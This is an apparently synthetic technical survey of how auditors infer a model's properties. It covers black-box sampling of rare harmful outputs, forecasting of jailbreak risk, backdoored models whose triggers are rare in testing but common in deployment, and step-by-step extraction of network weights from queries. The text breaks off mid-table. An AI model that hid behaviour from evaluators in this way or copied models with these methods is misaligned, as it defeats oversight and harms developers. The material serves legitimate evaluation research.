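# Inferring the properties of a trained model from limited access: what outputs, weights and training records reveal, and where computation sets the limit

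## What an auditor can see and what counts as efficient inference

A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, which an automatic procedure adjusted until the program's outputs fitted a body of data. Reading the weights does not reveal what the program will do. Anyone who relies on a model or regulates it therefore has to infer its properties, such as how often it makes mistakes, whether some unusual input triggers harmful behaviour, how large it is and what data it was trained on. An auditor is anyone who makes these inferences, whether a public authority, a hired evaluator, a customer or a competitor.

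What an auditor can learn about a model depends on what the developer lets them see and how much computation they can use. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) set up the study of machine learning in similar terms, by specifying how information reaches the learner and asking what the learner can work out in a reasonable number of steps. Regulation creates much of the demand for a theory of what auditors can infer, and most of that theory comes from Valiant's framework, cryptography, and security research on copying models through their public interfaces.

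### Levels of access

An auditor with the least access receives a fixed set of outputs and cannot request more. Auditors are close to this position under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023 and requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Under the city's rules, the auditor must compute selection rates by sex and race from historical data, meaning decisions the tool has already made. The auditor may use artificial test cases only when there is too little historical data for statistically significant results. The rules also forbid guessing an applicant's race or sex, so applicants who never stated one are left out of the corresponding analysis. From these records, the auditor cannot tell how the tool would have scored the same applicant with one line of the résumé changed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the New York law as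 its running case, concludes that auditors almost always need to submit their own inputs for an audit to be informative.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and see its outputs, which for a language model are text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reviewed the access AI companies give outside evaluators and found that it is often only black-box and lasts only days. Anthropic gave outside evaluators a week or less with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Some evaluators with black-box access can also see the model's written reasoning, or get a version without its training to refuse harmful requests, while others see only what a paying customer sees.

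A richer kind of query returns numbers along with the text. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token accordingly. If a one-token reply has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of appearing, an auditor who sees only text would need about ten thousand queries to find it, while an auditor who sees the probabilities needs only one. Charnock and colleagues class access to these probabilities as grey-box access, together with permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the evaluator chooses.

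White-box access means that an auditor can read the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. It includes everything above, since an auditor who holds the weights can run the model, compute the logits and sample text at will.

Information about training is a separate kind of access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls "outside-the-box" access. It covers data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. Training data alone does not determine how a model behaves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the same data can yield many models that differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness, depending on the architecture, the settings and the starting weights. To determine the model's behavior from training information, an auditor would need a record complete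 enough to replay the whole run, including its random choices, and would have to carry out that computation. A partial record still helps an auditor decide where to look. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking objective gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", and the company did not detect until 2019 that this amplified emotional content, some of it misinformation. An auditor who had read the objective could have asked about that effect two years earlier.

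Do these distinctions make a provable difference? Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, showed that at least one of them does. Their illustration is a medical board auditing a program that assigns each patient a probability of surviving five years. The board receives a patient's file with an outcome attached. The outcome is either the real one or a simulated one, which comes from tossing a coin weighted by the program's own prediction. The program passes at tolerance ε if every test A in some agreed class accepts real and simulated files almost equally often:

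|Pr[A accepts a real file] − Pr[A accepts a simulated file]| ≤ ε.

The definition has four versions, from weakest to strongest. With no access, the board sees only the file and outcome. With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for that patient. With oracle access, it can ask for predictions on any other patient, real or invented. With code access, it can also read the program.

When tests have sample access and size s (counted in logic gates), a program of size on the order of s/ε² can always pass them, however complicated the disease. That guarantee fails with oracle access, under a standard conjecture about how long it takes to count cliques in a graph. Dwork and colleagues construct cases in which no program of comparably modest size can pass. The board asks the program for answers to easier cases and combines them into a check on a harder case that the board could not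 have computed alone. This works only if the board chooses its queries after seeing the file. The result shows that, for a fixed amount of computation, an auditor with queries can run tests that an auditor with only past predictions cannot. Because it concerns constructed diseases, it does not establish that query access would expose any particular hospital's software.

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) applies the hierarchy to AI safety testing. Passive, adaptive and white-box evaluators correspond to sample, oracle and code access, respectively. The last match is loose because the white-box evaluator can also draw inputs from the deployment setting, which is a separate ability from reading the weights.

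### Kinds of property

Many of the facts that auditors want are averages over inputs, such as an error rate, a refusal rate or the expected harm per thousand conversations. These averages depend on the distribution of inputs as well as the model. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test set contains hardly any snow and whose owner drives through snow on nearly every trip. The average measured on that test set can be accurate but useless to the owner.

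Whether a rare behaviour exists at all is a different question, because the answer doesn't depend on how inputs are distributed. The auditor asks whether any input, called a trigger, makes the model depart from its behaviour everywhere else. If someone put the behaviour there on purpose, it is a backdoor. One example proves that the behaviour exists, but tests that find nothing can't rule it out unless they cover every possible input.

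Internal facts concern the model's mechanism and include the number of layers, the hidden dimension (how many numbers the model carries from one layer to the next) and the individual weights. An auditor with white-box access can read most of these directly. Outputs reveal some of them but provably cannot reveal others. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives a short argument that outputs cannot determine the weights. In a common type of network, each neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise (a "ReLU"). Multiplying everything that feeds into such a neuron by 10 and dividing the weight on its output by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, as does reordering the neurons in a layer. Outputs can therefore yield at most a functionally equivalent network, one that agrees with the original on every input.

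An auditor who has the weights may still be unable to determine facts about training, such as whether a certain document was in the data, because two different training runs could in principle produce the same weights.

### Estimating, testing and learning

An auditor can estimate a property (the error rate is about 3 percent), test for it (the error rate is below 5 percent, yes or no), or learn the whole model and read off whatever is of interest. Estimating is at least as demanding as telling two candidates apart, and lower bounds exploit this. Suppose one model has a true risk of 0, another has a true risk of Δ, and a fair coin decides which one the auditor faces. Srivastava proves that any estimate then has an expected error of at least

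(Δ/4)(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the auditor's observations follow the same distribution under both models and 1 if they never overlap. Where the two models look alike to the auditor, no statistical method rescues the estimate.

Learning the whole model has two standard definitions. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner receives random inputs from an unknown distribution, each labeled with the target function's output. It knows only that the target belongs to a given class of functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a hypothesis that disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of inputs from that distribution.

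In learning with membership queries, the learner picks the inputs and gets the target's output on each. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, pairs these queries with a stricter standard, exact identification, which requires the learner's single final guess to be right on every input.

The first setting resembles an auditor with a file of past outputs, the second an auditor with black-box access. Judged by the number of examples alone, PAC learning looks surprisingly cheap. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a survey of the field, gives the basic bound: any hypothesis from a class H that fits

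m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

random examples is, with probability 1 − δ, wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Apply this to a yes-or-no classifier with a billion weights of 8 bits each. There are 2 to the power of 8 billion such networks, so ln |H| is about 5.5 billion, and for 1 percent error the bound asks for some 550 billion examples. That is a lot of data, though the number grows only in proportion to the length of the model's description. The difficulty is in the words "any hypothesis that fits". Somebody has to find one among those 2 to the power of 8 billion candidates, and the bound offers no help with the search.

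### One hidden input

A small example distinguishes a shortage of data from a shortage of computing power. An auditor can query a function that reads 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. The function either returns 0 on every input, or returns 1 on a single hidden input and 0 elsewhere. There are 2^100 possible inputs, about 1.3 × 10^30, so if the hidden input is random, an auditor who submits a million queries finds it with probability around 8 × 10^−25. Otherwise the auditor sees a million zeros, the same result the zero function would give. Choosing the queries cleverly does not help, because each 0 rules out one candidate for the hidden input and gives no information about the rest.

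Angluin quantifies this by imagining an opponent who has not settled on a hidden n-bit input and answers "no" while at least two candidates remain. Identifying the input then takes 2^n − 1 queries. This is an information limit, so it applies even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. With fewer queries, at least two candidates fit all the replies.

The same functions are nevertheless easy to PAC-learn, because a number of random examples that grows linearly with n is enough. If none of the examples returns a 1, the hidden input is very probably so rare under the distribution that "always 0" is approximately correct. An auditor can therefore have a very accurate model of the function, by the PAC standard, without knowing whether the hidden input exists.

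Suppose the auditor now has the program's code. The code determines the output on every input, so no data is missing. If it reads "return 1 if the input is 0110…", the auditor can see at a glance that some input makes it return 1. But suppose the program instead stores 100 large whole numbers and a target, adds up the numbers whose positions hold a 1 in the input, and returns 1 when the total equals the target. Deciding whether any input makes it return 1 is then the subset-sum problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every input at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Faster methods exist, but their running time still grows exponentially with the number of bits. If the program uses a good cryptographic scrambling function instead of addition, nobody knows how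 to do much better than trying every input. This limit is computational, because the auditor has all the information needed to answer the question but cannot carry out the computation.

Neural networks can run into both. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks, two layers deep and 3k neurons wide, that respond to only a tiny fraction of their inputs. If each input feature can take p values, copying such a network exactly takes on the order of p^k queries, even when every query returns logits. For images with 8-bit pixels and k = 10, the network is only 30 neurons wide, but copying it takes about 2^80 queries. They also show, by encoding the subset-sum problem in a pair of networks, that testing whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no efficient algorithm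 is known.

### Worst case and average case

Copying or checking real networks may still be feasible. In the same paper, Jagielski and colleagues recover a working equivalent of a two-layer network through queries alone, under assumptions that exclude the pathological networks in their theorems.

A worst-case hardness theorem and a successful average-case result can both hold for the same class of models. The hardness theorem says that every efficient method fails on at least one model in the class, which does not rule out success on the others. An average-case result concerns models drawn from a stated distribution and allows some failures. For example, suppose each program in a collection compares its input with a secret string. Nearly all of them store the string in plain view, but one in a million stores it only in scrambled form. Reading the code finds the secret in 99.9999 percent of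 the programs, even though there may be no efficient method that finds it in all of them.

Learning can still be hard in the average case. Jagielski and colleagues cite an earlier result that learning a deep network with random weights takes a number of samples exponential in its depth, for any learner that uses the data only through noisy aggregate statistics, as gradient descent does. Cryptography needs this kind of hardness because a cipher must resist attack for typical keys, not just a few. According to Servedio, results showing that a function is hard to learn in one particular form rest on worst-case assumptions such as P ≠ NP, while showing that no efficient learner can predict it, whatever form the hypothesis takes, requires stronger average-case assumptions.

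Which kind of theorem matters to an auditor depends on where the model came from. A developer with something to hide can choose a hard case, so worst-case limits apply in full. Ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce one, but nobody has written down the distribution of models that training produces, so average-case theorems about random weights are a rough substitute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a version of this gap as an open problem in *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda. Most encryption needs large circuits, and AISI asks whether the known hardness results for detecting backdoors would still hold if a model's top-level structure were assumed to be a small circuit that calls simpler learned rules.

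## Estimating average and rare behaviour by sampling outputs

An auditor with black-box access can estimate how often a model behaves in a certain way by running it on randomly drawn inputs and counting the cases. This method, called Monte Carlo sampling, requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The number of samples needed depends on how precise the estimate must be and how rare the behaviour is.

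### The cost of sampling

Suppose the auditor scores each run from 0 (fine) to 1 (failure) and averages m independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average misses the true mean by more than ε:

Pr[error > ε] ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

To keep the chance of an error larger than ε below η, the auditor needs at most ln(2/η)/(2ε²) runs. Estimating to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 runs, and estimating to within a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many. This bound does not depend on the size of the model or the number of possible inputs.

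In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove that some models require on the order of 1/ε² runs however the auditor chooses the queries, even if each choice depends on earlier answers. Their hard case is a model that fails either slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Determining which is like detecting a small bias in a coin.

An estimate with a margin of error of one percentage point can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that m random runs show no failure is (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). An auditor who does ln(1/η)/p runs therefore has at least a 1 − η chance of seeing a failure. When p is 1 in 10,000, an auditor who does 1,000 runs will see no failures about 90 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of seeing one requires about 30,000 runs.

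Measuring the failure rate p takes more runs than seeing one failure. The number of failures in m runs has a mean of pm and a standard deviation of about √(pm), so estimating p with a standard error of p/10 takes about 100 failures, or 100/p runs.

| True rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Runs for a standard error of 10% of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
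| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

The middle column also shows how many runs without a failure an auditor needs to put an upper bound on the rate. After 30,000 such runs, the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A service that handles a million such requests a day could still fail almost 100 times a day. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on realistic conversations, has the same limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the simulation loses resolution once the behaviour is rare enough.

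All these figures assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. If the two distributions differ by a total variation distance of 0.05, the measured failure rate can be off by five percentage points, and extra runs will not reduce that error.

### Behaviour that tests rarely trigger

Srivastava works out how large the mismatch can get for a model whose triggers are rare in testing and common in use. The model computes whether each input is a trigger and, if it is not, behaves exactly as a safe model would. Triggers make up at most a fraction p of test inputs and at least a fraction d of inputs in use. L is the difference between the average loss on triggers and the average loss on other inputs. One of Srivastava's examples is a language model whose benchmark contains hardly any abusive messages but whose users often send them.

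Compare such a model with a safe one. Their risks in use differ by at least dL. On a single random test, their outputs can differ only if the input happens to be a trigger, so all m tests miss the triggers with probability at least (1 − p)^m, and in that case the auditor sees the same thing from both models. Substituting this into the two-model bound given earlier, (Δ/4)(1 − TV), shows that any estimate has an expected error of at least

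(dL/4)(1 − p)^m

on one of the two models. Let triggers be 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 1 in 10 inputs in use, and let the model fail on every trigger and nowhere else. Its true risk is then 10 percent, against 0 for the safe model. After 1,000 random tests the bound is 2.3 percentage points, and after 30,000 it has fallen to 0.12. The factor of 4 is generous to the auditor. One who has seen only clean tests and hedges by answering "5 percent" is wrong by five points whichever model it is.

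An auditor who chooses the queries might do better, since nothing confines them to the test distribution. Srivastava blocks this by scattering the triggers with a random hash function, which assigns every input a number between 0 and 1. An input is a trigger if its number is below p. A polynomial with m random coefficients is enough for this, because its values at any m different inputs are independent, so the earlier answers do not help with the next query. Each query then hits a trigger with probability p, however the auditor picks it, and the expected error is at least

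(pL/4)(1 − mp).

This bound no longer depends on d, the rate in use. With the same numbers as before, the guaranteed error is about 0.002 percentage points, a thousand times smaller than for random tests. The reason, as Srivastava concedes, is that a hash that scatters triggers evenly over test inputs also scatters them evenly over the inputs in use, so on average only a fraction p of those are triggers too. A large gap between testing and use therefore requires either privileged information (whoever supplies the deployed inputs knows where the triggers are) or a computational assumption. The abstract on the preprint's listing page states a stronger adaptive bound, dL/16, which the paper does not prove.

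In Srivastava's cryptographic version, the privileged information is a secret key. Each input is a pair (x, y), and it is a trigger if f(y) = x, where f is a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without the key. The deployment environment holds the key and can find a y that turns any x into a trigger, so d = 1, while a random pair of n-bit strings is a trigger with probability 2^(−n). Srivastava argues that no efficient auditor without the key can tell this model from a safe one, provided the auditor also cannot compute f. Otherwise, the auditor could find a trigger by picking any y and submitting (f(y), y).

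Even with that condition, the proof has a gap. One-wayness makes f hard to reverse on random values, but some pairs can still be easy to guess. The RSA function, a standard candidate, raises y to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number. It maps 1 to 1, so an auditor who submits (1, 1) has found a trigger. If the auditor sees only outputs, a long random password known only to users would give the same separation without any cryptography. Cryptography matters more once the auditor can read the code.

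The paper is a single-author preprint from February 2026. Its listing that month showed one version and no journal or conference. One of its later proofs, about white-box probes, still contains a failed calculation followed by a correction. This has little bearing on the bound for random tests, which follows from a textbook argument that a reader can check in a few lines. Srivastava does not claim that ordinary training produces such models.

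Wu and colleagues, in a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reach a related conclusion about checking that a model is correct on every input. For models that read n bits and belong to a rich enough class, such as logic circuits of a given size, telling a perfect model from one with M wrong answers can take on the order of 2^n/M queries. This number is again one over the failure rate, and it can exceed the length of the model's full description.

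### Searching for failures

Methods that need fewer runs than plain sampling all rely on warning signs other than the failures themselves, such as a near miss or an input on which the model does slightly worse than on similar inputs. Srivastava's models by definition show no such signs, so the bounds above apply to these methods too. The methods can still help a great deal with models whose failures are less well hidden.

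Adversarial search, or red teaming, looks for inputs that make the model fail rather than measuring how often it fails. Another model may write the attacks, or an optimiser may adjust the prompt word by word. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that an optimiser can find a failure too rare for any user to encounter, and can miss a common one by varying the wrong part of the input or getting stuck on a mediocre attack. According to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), training a model against the attacks found by one search method gives only weak protection against other methods.

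The simplest way to search for rare behaviour is to sample many answers to the same question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. With the most likely word chosen at each step, Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6 percent of the requests and Olmo-3-7B with 0.3 percent. With 10,000 random answers per request, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose to 74 percent for Llama and 17.9 percent for Olmo.

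A second language model judged which answers were harmful. At this scale, if the judge wrongly flagged just one answer in 10,000 at random, those errors alone would leave 63 percent of requests with at least one answer marked harmful. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling combines a search with a measurement. The auditor draws inputs from an altered distribution Q, in which failures are more common than in the original distribution P, and gives each result a weight that undoes the change:

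failure rate under P = average, over inputs x drawn from Q, of [P(x)/Q(x)] × fail(x),

where fail(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Say that users send a certain kind of message once in 10,000 requests and the auditor sends it once in 10. Each failure on such a message then counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. If the model fails on half of these messages and on nothing else, 1,000 tests produce about 50 failures, and the estimate is 50 × (1/1,000)/1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is correct. Plain sampling would probably have shown no failures at all.

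In this form the method is fully black-box. The auditor needs only the model's answers and the probability of each input under P and under Q. However, Q must include every input on which the model might fail. If the auditor never sends some kind of message, the estimate leaves out failures on it, and nothing in the results shows that they are missing. If the auditor sends it much too rarely, most estimates are too low and an occasional one is far too high.

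Wu and colleagues use the same weights to cover several deployment settings with one set of tests. Testing k settings separately takes k times as many tests as testing one, and in the worst case no method needs fewer. When the settings overlap, on the order of (1 + V) ln(k/η)/ε² tests are enough for all of them, where V measures how far the settings lie from the best single test distribution. V is 0 if the settings are identical and k − 1 if they have no inputs in common, in which case sharing tests no longer reduces the number needed.

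Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, tested how well this works on events too rare to sample. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and the event was a particular token being the model's top choice on a random input. They picked tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and established the true rates with 4.3 billion runs per model and input distribution. They then limited each estimator to 65,536 runs, too few for most of these events to occur even once under plain sampling.

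Importance sampling did better than both plain sampling and extrapolation from the model's internal activations, which belongs with estimates from weights. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find a good Q, so their versions need white-box access. They also note that importance sampling is at least as hard as adversarial search, because if the auditor can't find a failing input, the estimate will probably be zero.

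Ordinary squared error is poorly suited to comparing such estimates because it hardly distinguishes one in a million from one in a billion. Wu and Hilton instead use the penalty r − ln r − 1, where r is the ratio of the true rate to the estimated one. An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives 1.4. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a wider family of scoring rules for the same purpose, since a low estimate can hide a real failure while a high one wastes an auditor's effort on a false alarm.

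Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to answers instead of inputs. They fix a request and estimate how often the model answers it harmfully. To get more harmful answers, they make the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its activations. They then sample from this altered model and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates match plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers are enough to estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000.

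Angell and colleagues checked the method against 10,000 plain samples per request and excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in those samples, so the measured accuracy covers rates down to about 1 in 10,000. The paper also reports much smaller values, including one of 5 in a trillion, but there is no ground truth for these. Altering the activations requires the weights, though they suggest that access to output probabilities and permission to write the start of the model's answer might be enough.

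The study's most useful finding for an auditor may be how much the wording of a request matters. Another model rephrased each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

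### Splitting a rare event into steps

If an auditor can grade how severe each answer is, they can also estimate the rate of a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a probability of about one in ten given the step before. The auditor runs a batch of inputs, keeps the tenth that produce the worst answers, generates variations of those inputs whose answers are at least as bad, and repeats the process. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the event's rate. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that this reduces the number of runs needed from roughly 100/p to N × |log₁₀ p|, where p is the event's probability and N is the batch size. For a one-in-a-million event and batches of 1,000, that means 6,000 runs instead of 100 million.

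Eshra and colleagues do this with black-box access alone. They tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for answers that run on far too long, a failure that wastes computing power, and estimated its probability with as few as 200 runs. Answer length works well as a severity score because it rises smoothly. The drawback is that the inputs are artificial. The method uses a separate model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, and the estimated rates apply to those strings. Eshra and colleagues say the figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions and do not estimate how often the failure happens in use.

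Many failures have no such score. When a model refuses a dangerous request, it isn't obvious from the answer how close it came to complying. *SCARCE* tries to learn a score from data, and reports an average error of 2.6 percent in one test on simulated conversations where at least one user in 1,000 was hostile. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's internal representations to judge which half-written answers are heading towards a failure, and devotes more computation to continuing those, which again requires white-box access. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

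### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast failures that testing has not yet produced. For each test query, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a 1 in 1,000 chance probably looks safe if the auditor asks it once, but its probability helps predict how likely the worst queries in a larger set are to produce the behaviour.

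The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, for the score ψ = −ln(−ln P), where P is now the elicitation probability. Far enough up the tail, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ is then close to the straight line aψ + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to find the score that one query in n should exceed.

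In effect, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln P by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-worst has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the worst has 1 in 1,000. Between them, −ln P falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is e^(−3.9), or about 2 percent.

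Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries to 2024 Claude models about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail method, and underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

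Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which requires an interface that returns token probabilities. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled 100 to 500 text answers per query. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues replace the probability of the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. Using 30 percent of a set of 7,725 rephrased requests, they closely predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70 percent, though both parts contained rephrasings of the same original requests.

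The method assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, an assumption that attackers who adapt to the model will violate. It also assumes that the ten worst test queries already lie in the part of the tail where the line is straight. Safety training does not necessarily make that more likely. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that lowering every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so a forecast that was too low before the training may still be too low afterwards. The paper proposes training models specifically to make their tails easier to forecast. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating over six.

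## Recovering a network's weights from chosen queries

An auditor who can choose a network's inputs and see its outputs as precise numbers can, for some networks, work out the weights and so obtain a copy of the network. This reveals much more than sampling, which uses the outputs only as statistics. So far it works on fairly small networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their input is positive.

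### What counts as a copy

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three kinds of copy. A high-accuracy copy gets the task right. A high-fidelity copy gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes, on inputs from a chosen distribution. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same answers on every input. Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the original makes mistakes. If a credit model wrongly rejects applicants from one district, a copy that approves them is more accurate, but an auditor who studies that copy will miss the fault.

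Most copying attacks train a new model on the original's answers. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on a billion proprietary images, drawing their queries from a public set of 1.3 million. Training can produce an accurate copy, but they argue that it is poorly suited to producing one that closely matches the original's outputs. To reconstruct a two-layer network, they instead computed its weights directly.

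Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the direct approach to deeper networks and loosened the definition of equivalence to allow for rounding. Two networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if, for an input x drawn from that set,

Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

When δ is 0, ε is the worst-case error.

### Reading weights from changes of slope

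A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As the input moves, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches between active and inactive. The rate then jumps by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights.

Take a network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x − 2) + 2 · max(0, 4 − x).

The auditor sees only the network's outputs. Queries at 0 and 0.1 return 8 and 7.8, so the slope there is −2. Pairs of queries near 2 and near 10 give slopes of 4 and 6. The three lines are therefore 8 − 2x, 2 + 4x and 6x − 6. The first two cross at x = 1 and the last two at x = 4. Queries at these crossings return the predicted values, so the neurons switch there.

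The slope rises by 6 at the first switch and by 2 at the second. Each rise equals the size of the neuron's incoming weight times its outgoing weight, here 2 × 3 and 1 × 2. The auditor can't tell 2 × 3 from 1 × 6 and doesn't need to, because both give the same function.

The auditor still needs to find a sign for each neuron, because a slope increase of 6 at x = 1 fits a neuron active to the right of 1 as well as one active to the left. The two neurons allow four combinations, which give slopes of 0, −6, −2 and −8 at the far left. The measured slope there was −2, so only the second neuron is active there. The auditor's copy is 6 · max(0, x − 1) + 2 · max(0, 4 − x), which equals the original everywhere.

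When a network has many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, each first-layer neuron switches along a flat boundary through the input space. At a point on that boundary, the auditor measures the change of slope along each pixel. If the slope changes by 6 along one pixel and by 3 along another, the first weight is twice the size of the second. Moving along both pixels at once gives a change of 9 if the two weights have the same sign and 3 if they have opposite signs. These comparisons leave one unknown sign per neuron instead of one per weight.

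Once the first layer is known, the auditor can compute its outputs and treat the rest as a smaller network. This "peeling" gets harder with each layer. The auditor no longer controls the inputs to the layer under attack, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number and about half of the neurons output zero on any given input. When a neuron outputs zero, the query reveals nothing about the weights applied to that output. According to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), different points on the same neuron's boundary can reveal complementary subsets of its weights, so the auditor collects many points and combines the subsets.

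Errors also accumulate from one layer to the next. Carlini and colleagues report that a basic version of the attack recovers the first layer to within about 10^−6, but the error grows to 10^−4 by the second layer, which can be enough to prevent recovery of the third. They added a refinement step after each layer that doubles the number of correct digits.

### From one hidden layer to eight

The 2020 paper's best-known result is the extraction of a handwritten-digit classifier with about 100,000 weights. The attack took roughly 3 million (2^21.5) queries and less than an hour of computation, and the copy's worst-case error was 2^−25, or about 3 × 10^−8. The earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of the same shape, and its copy had a worst-case error of about 34.

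Recovering this network was easier than its number of weights suggests, because it has one hidden layer and nearly all its weights connect the pixels to that layer, whose inputs the auditor fully controls. The deepest network in the paper had three hidden layers and 1,110 weights. The missing signs were the obstacle to going further. Unless the layers narrowed sharply, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations.

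*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with an efficient test. The test starts at a point where the neuron is about to switch and nudges the input in a direction that affects this neuron strongly and the others weakly. The neuron blocks the change if the nudge pushes it to its inactive side, but passes the change through to the output if the nudge pushes it the other way. Comparing the two directions at about 200 points usually settles the sign. For an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million weights, the method found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

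That experiment recovered only the signs. The researchers took the sizes of the weights as given, assuming the 2020 method could supply them. But in tests by Foerster and colleagues in 2024, that method failed beyond the third hidden layer. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to two causes. First, deep in a network, the outputs feeding a neuron vary in too few independent ways near any one point, so the equations for its weights don't have a unique solution, and the method returned wrong weights. Second, the method sometimes mistook a neuron in a later layer for one in the layer under attack. Carlini and colleagues had expected such mistakes to produce random-looking results that an attacker could discard.

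The sign test also proved less reliable. When Liu and colleagues reran it on the same 256-neuron architecture with a cap on the number of points, it got 15 signs wrong. On a network with eight neurons per layer, it got up to three of the eight wrong in some layers. Combining it with a second method from the 2023 paper recovered every sign in both networks, given correct weights for the earlier layers.

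With these repairs, they carried out what they describe as the first complete polynomial-time extraction, with no step assumed. The table compares two of their networks with two from 2020.

| Network | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries | Error of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Carlini and colleagues | 1 | 100,000 | 3 million | 2^−25 at worst |
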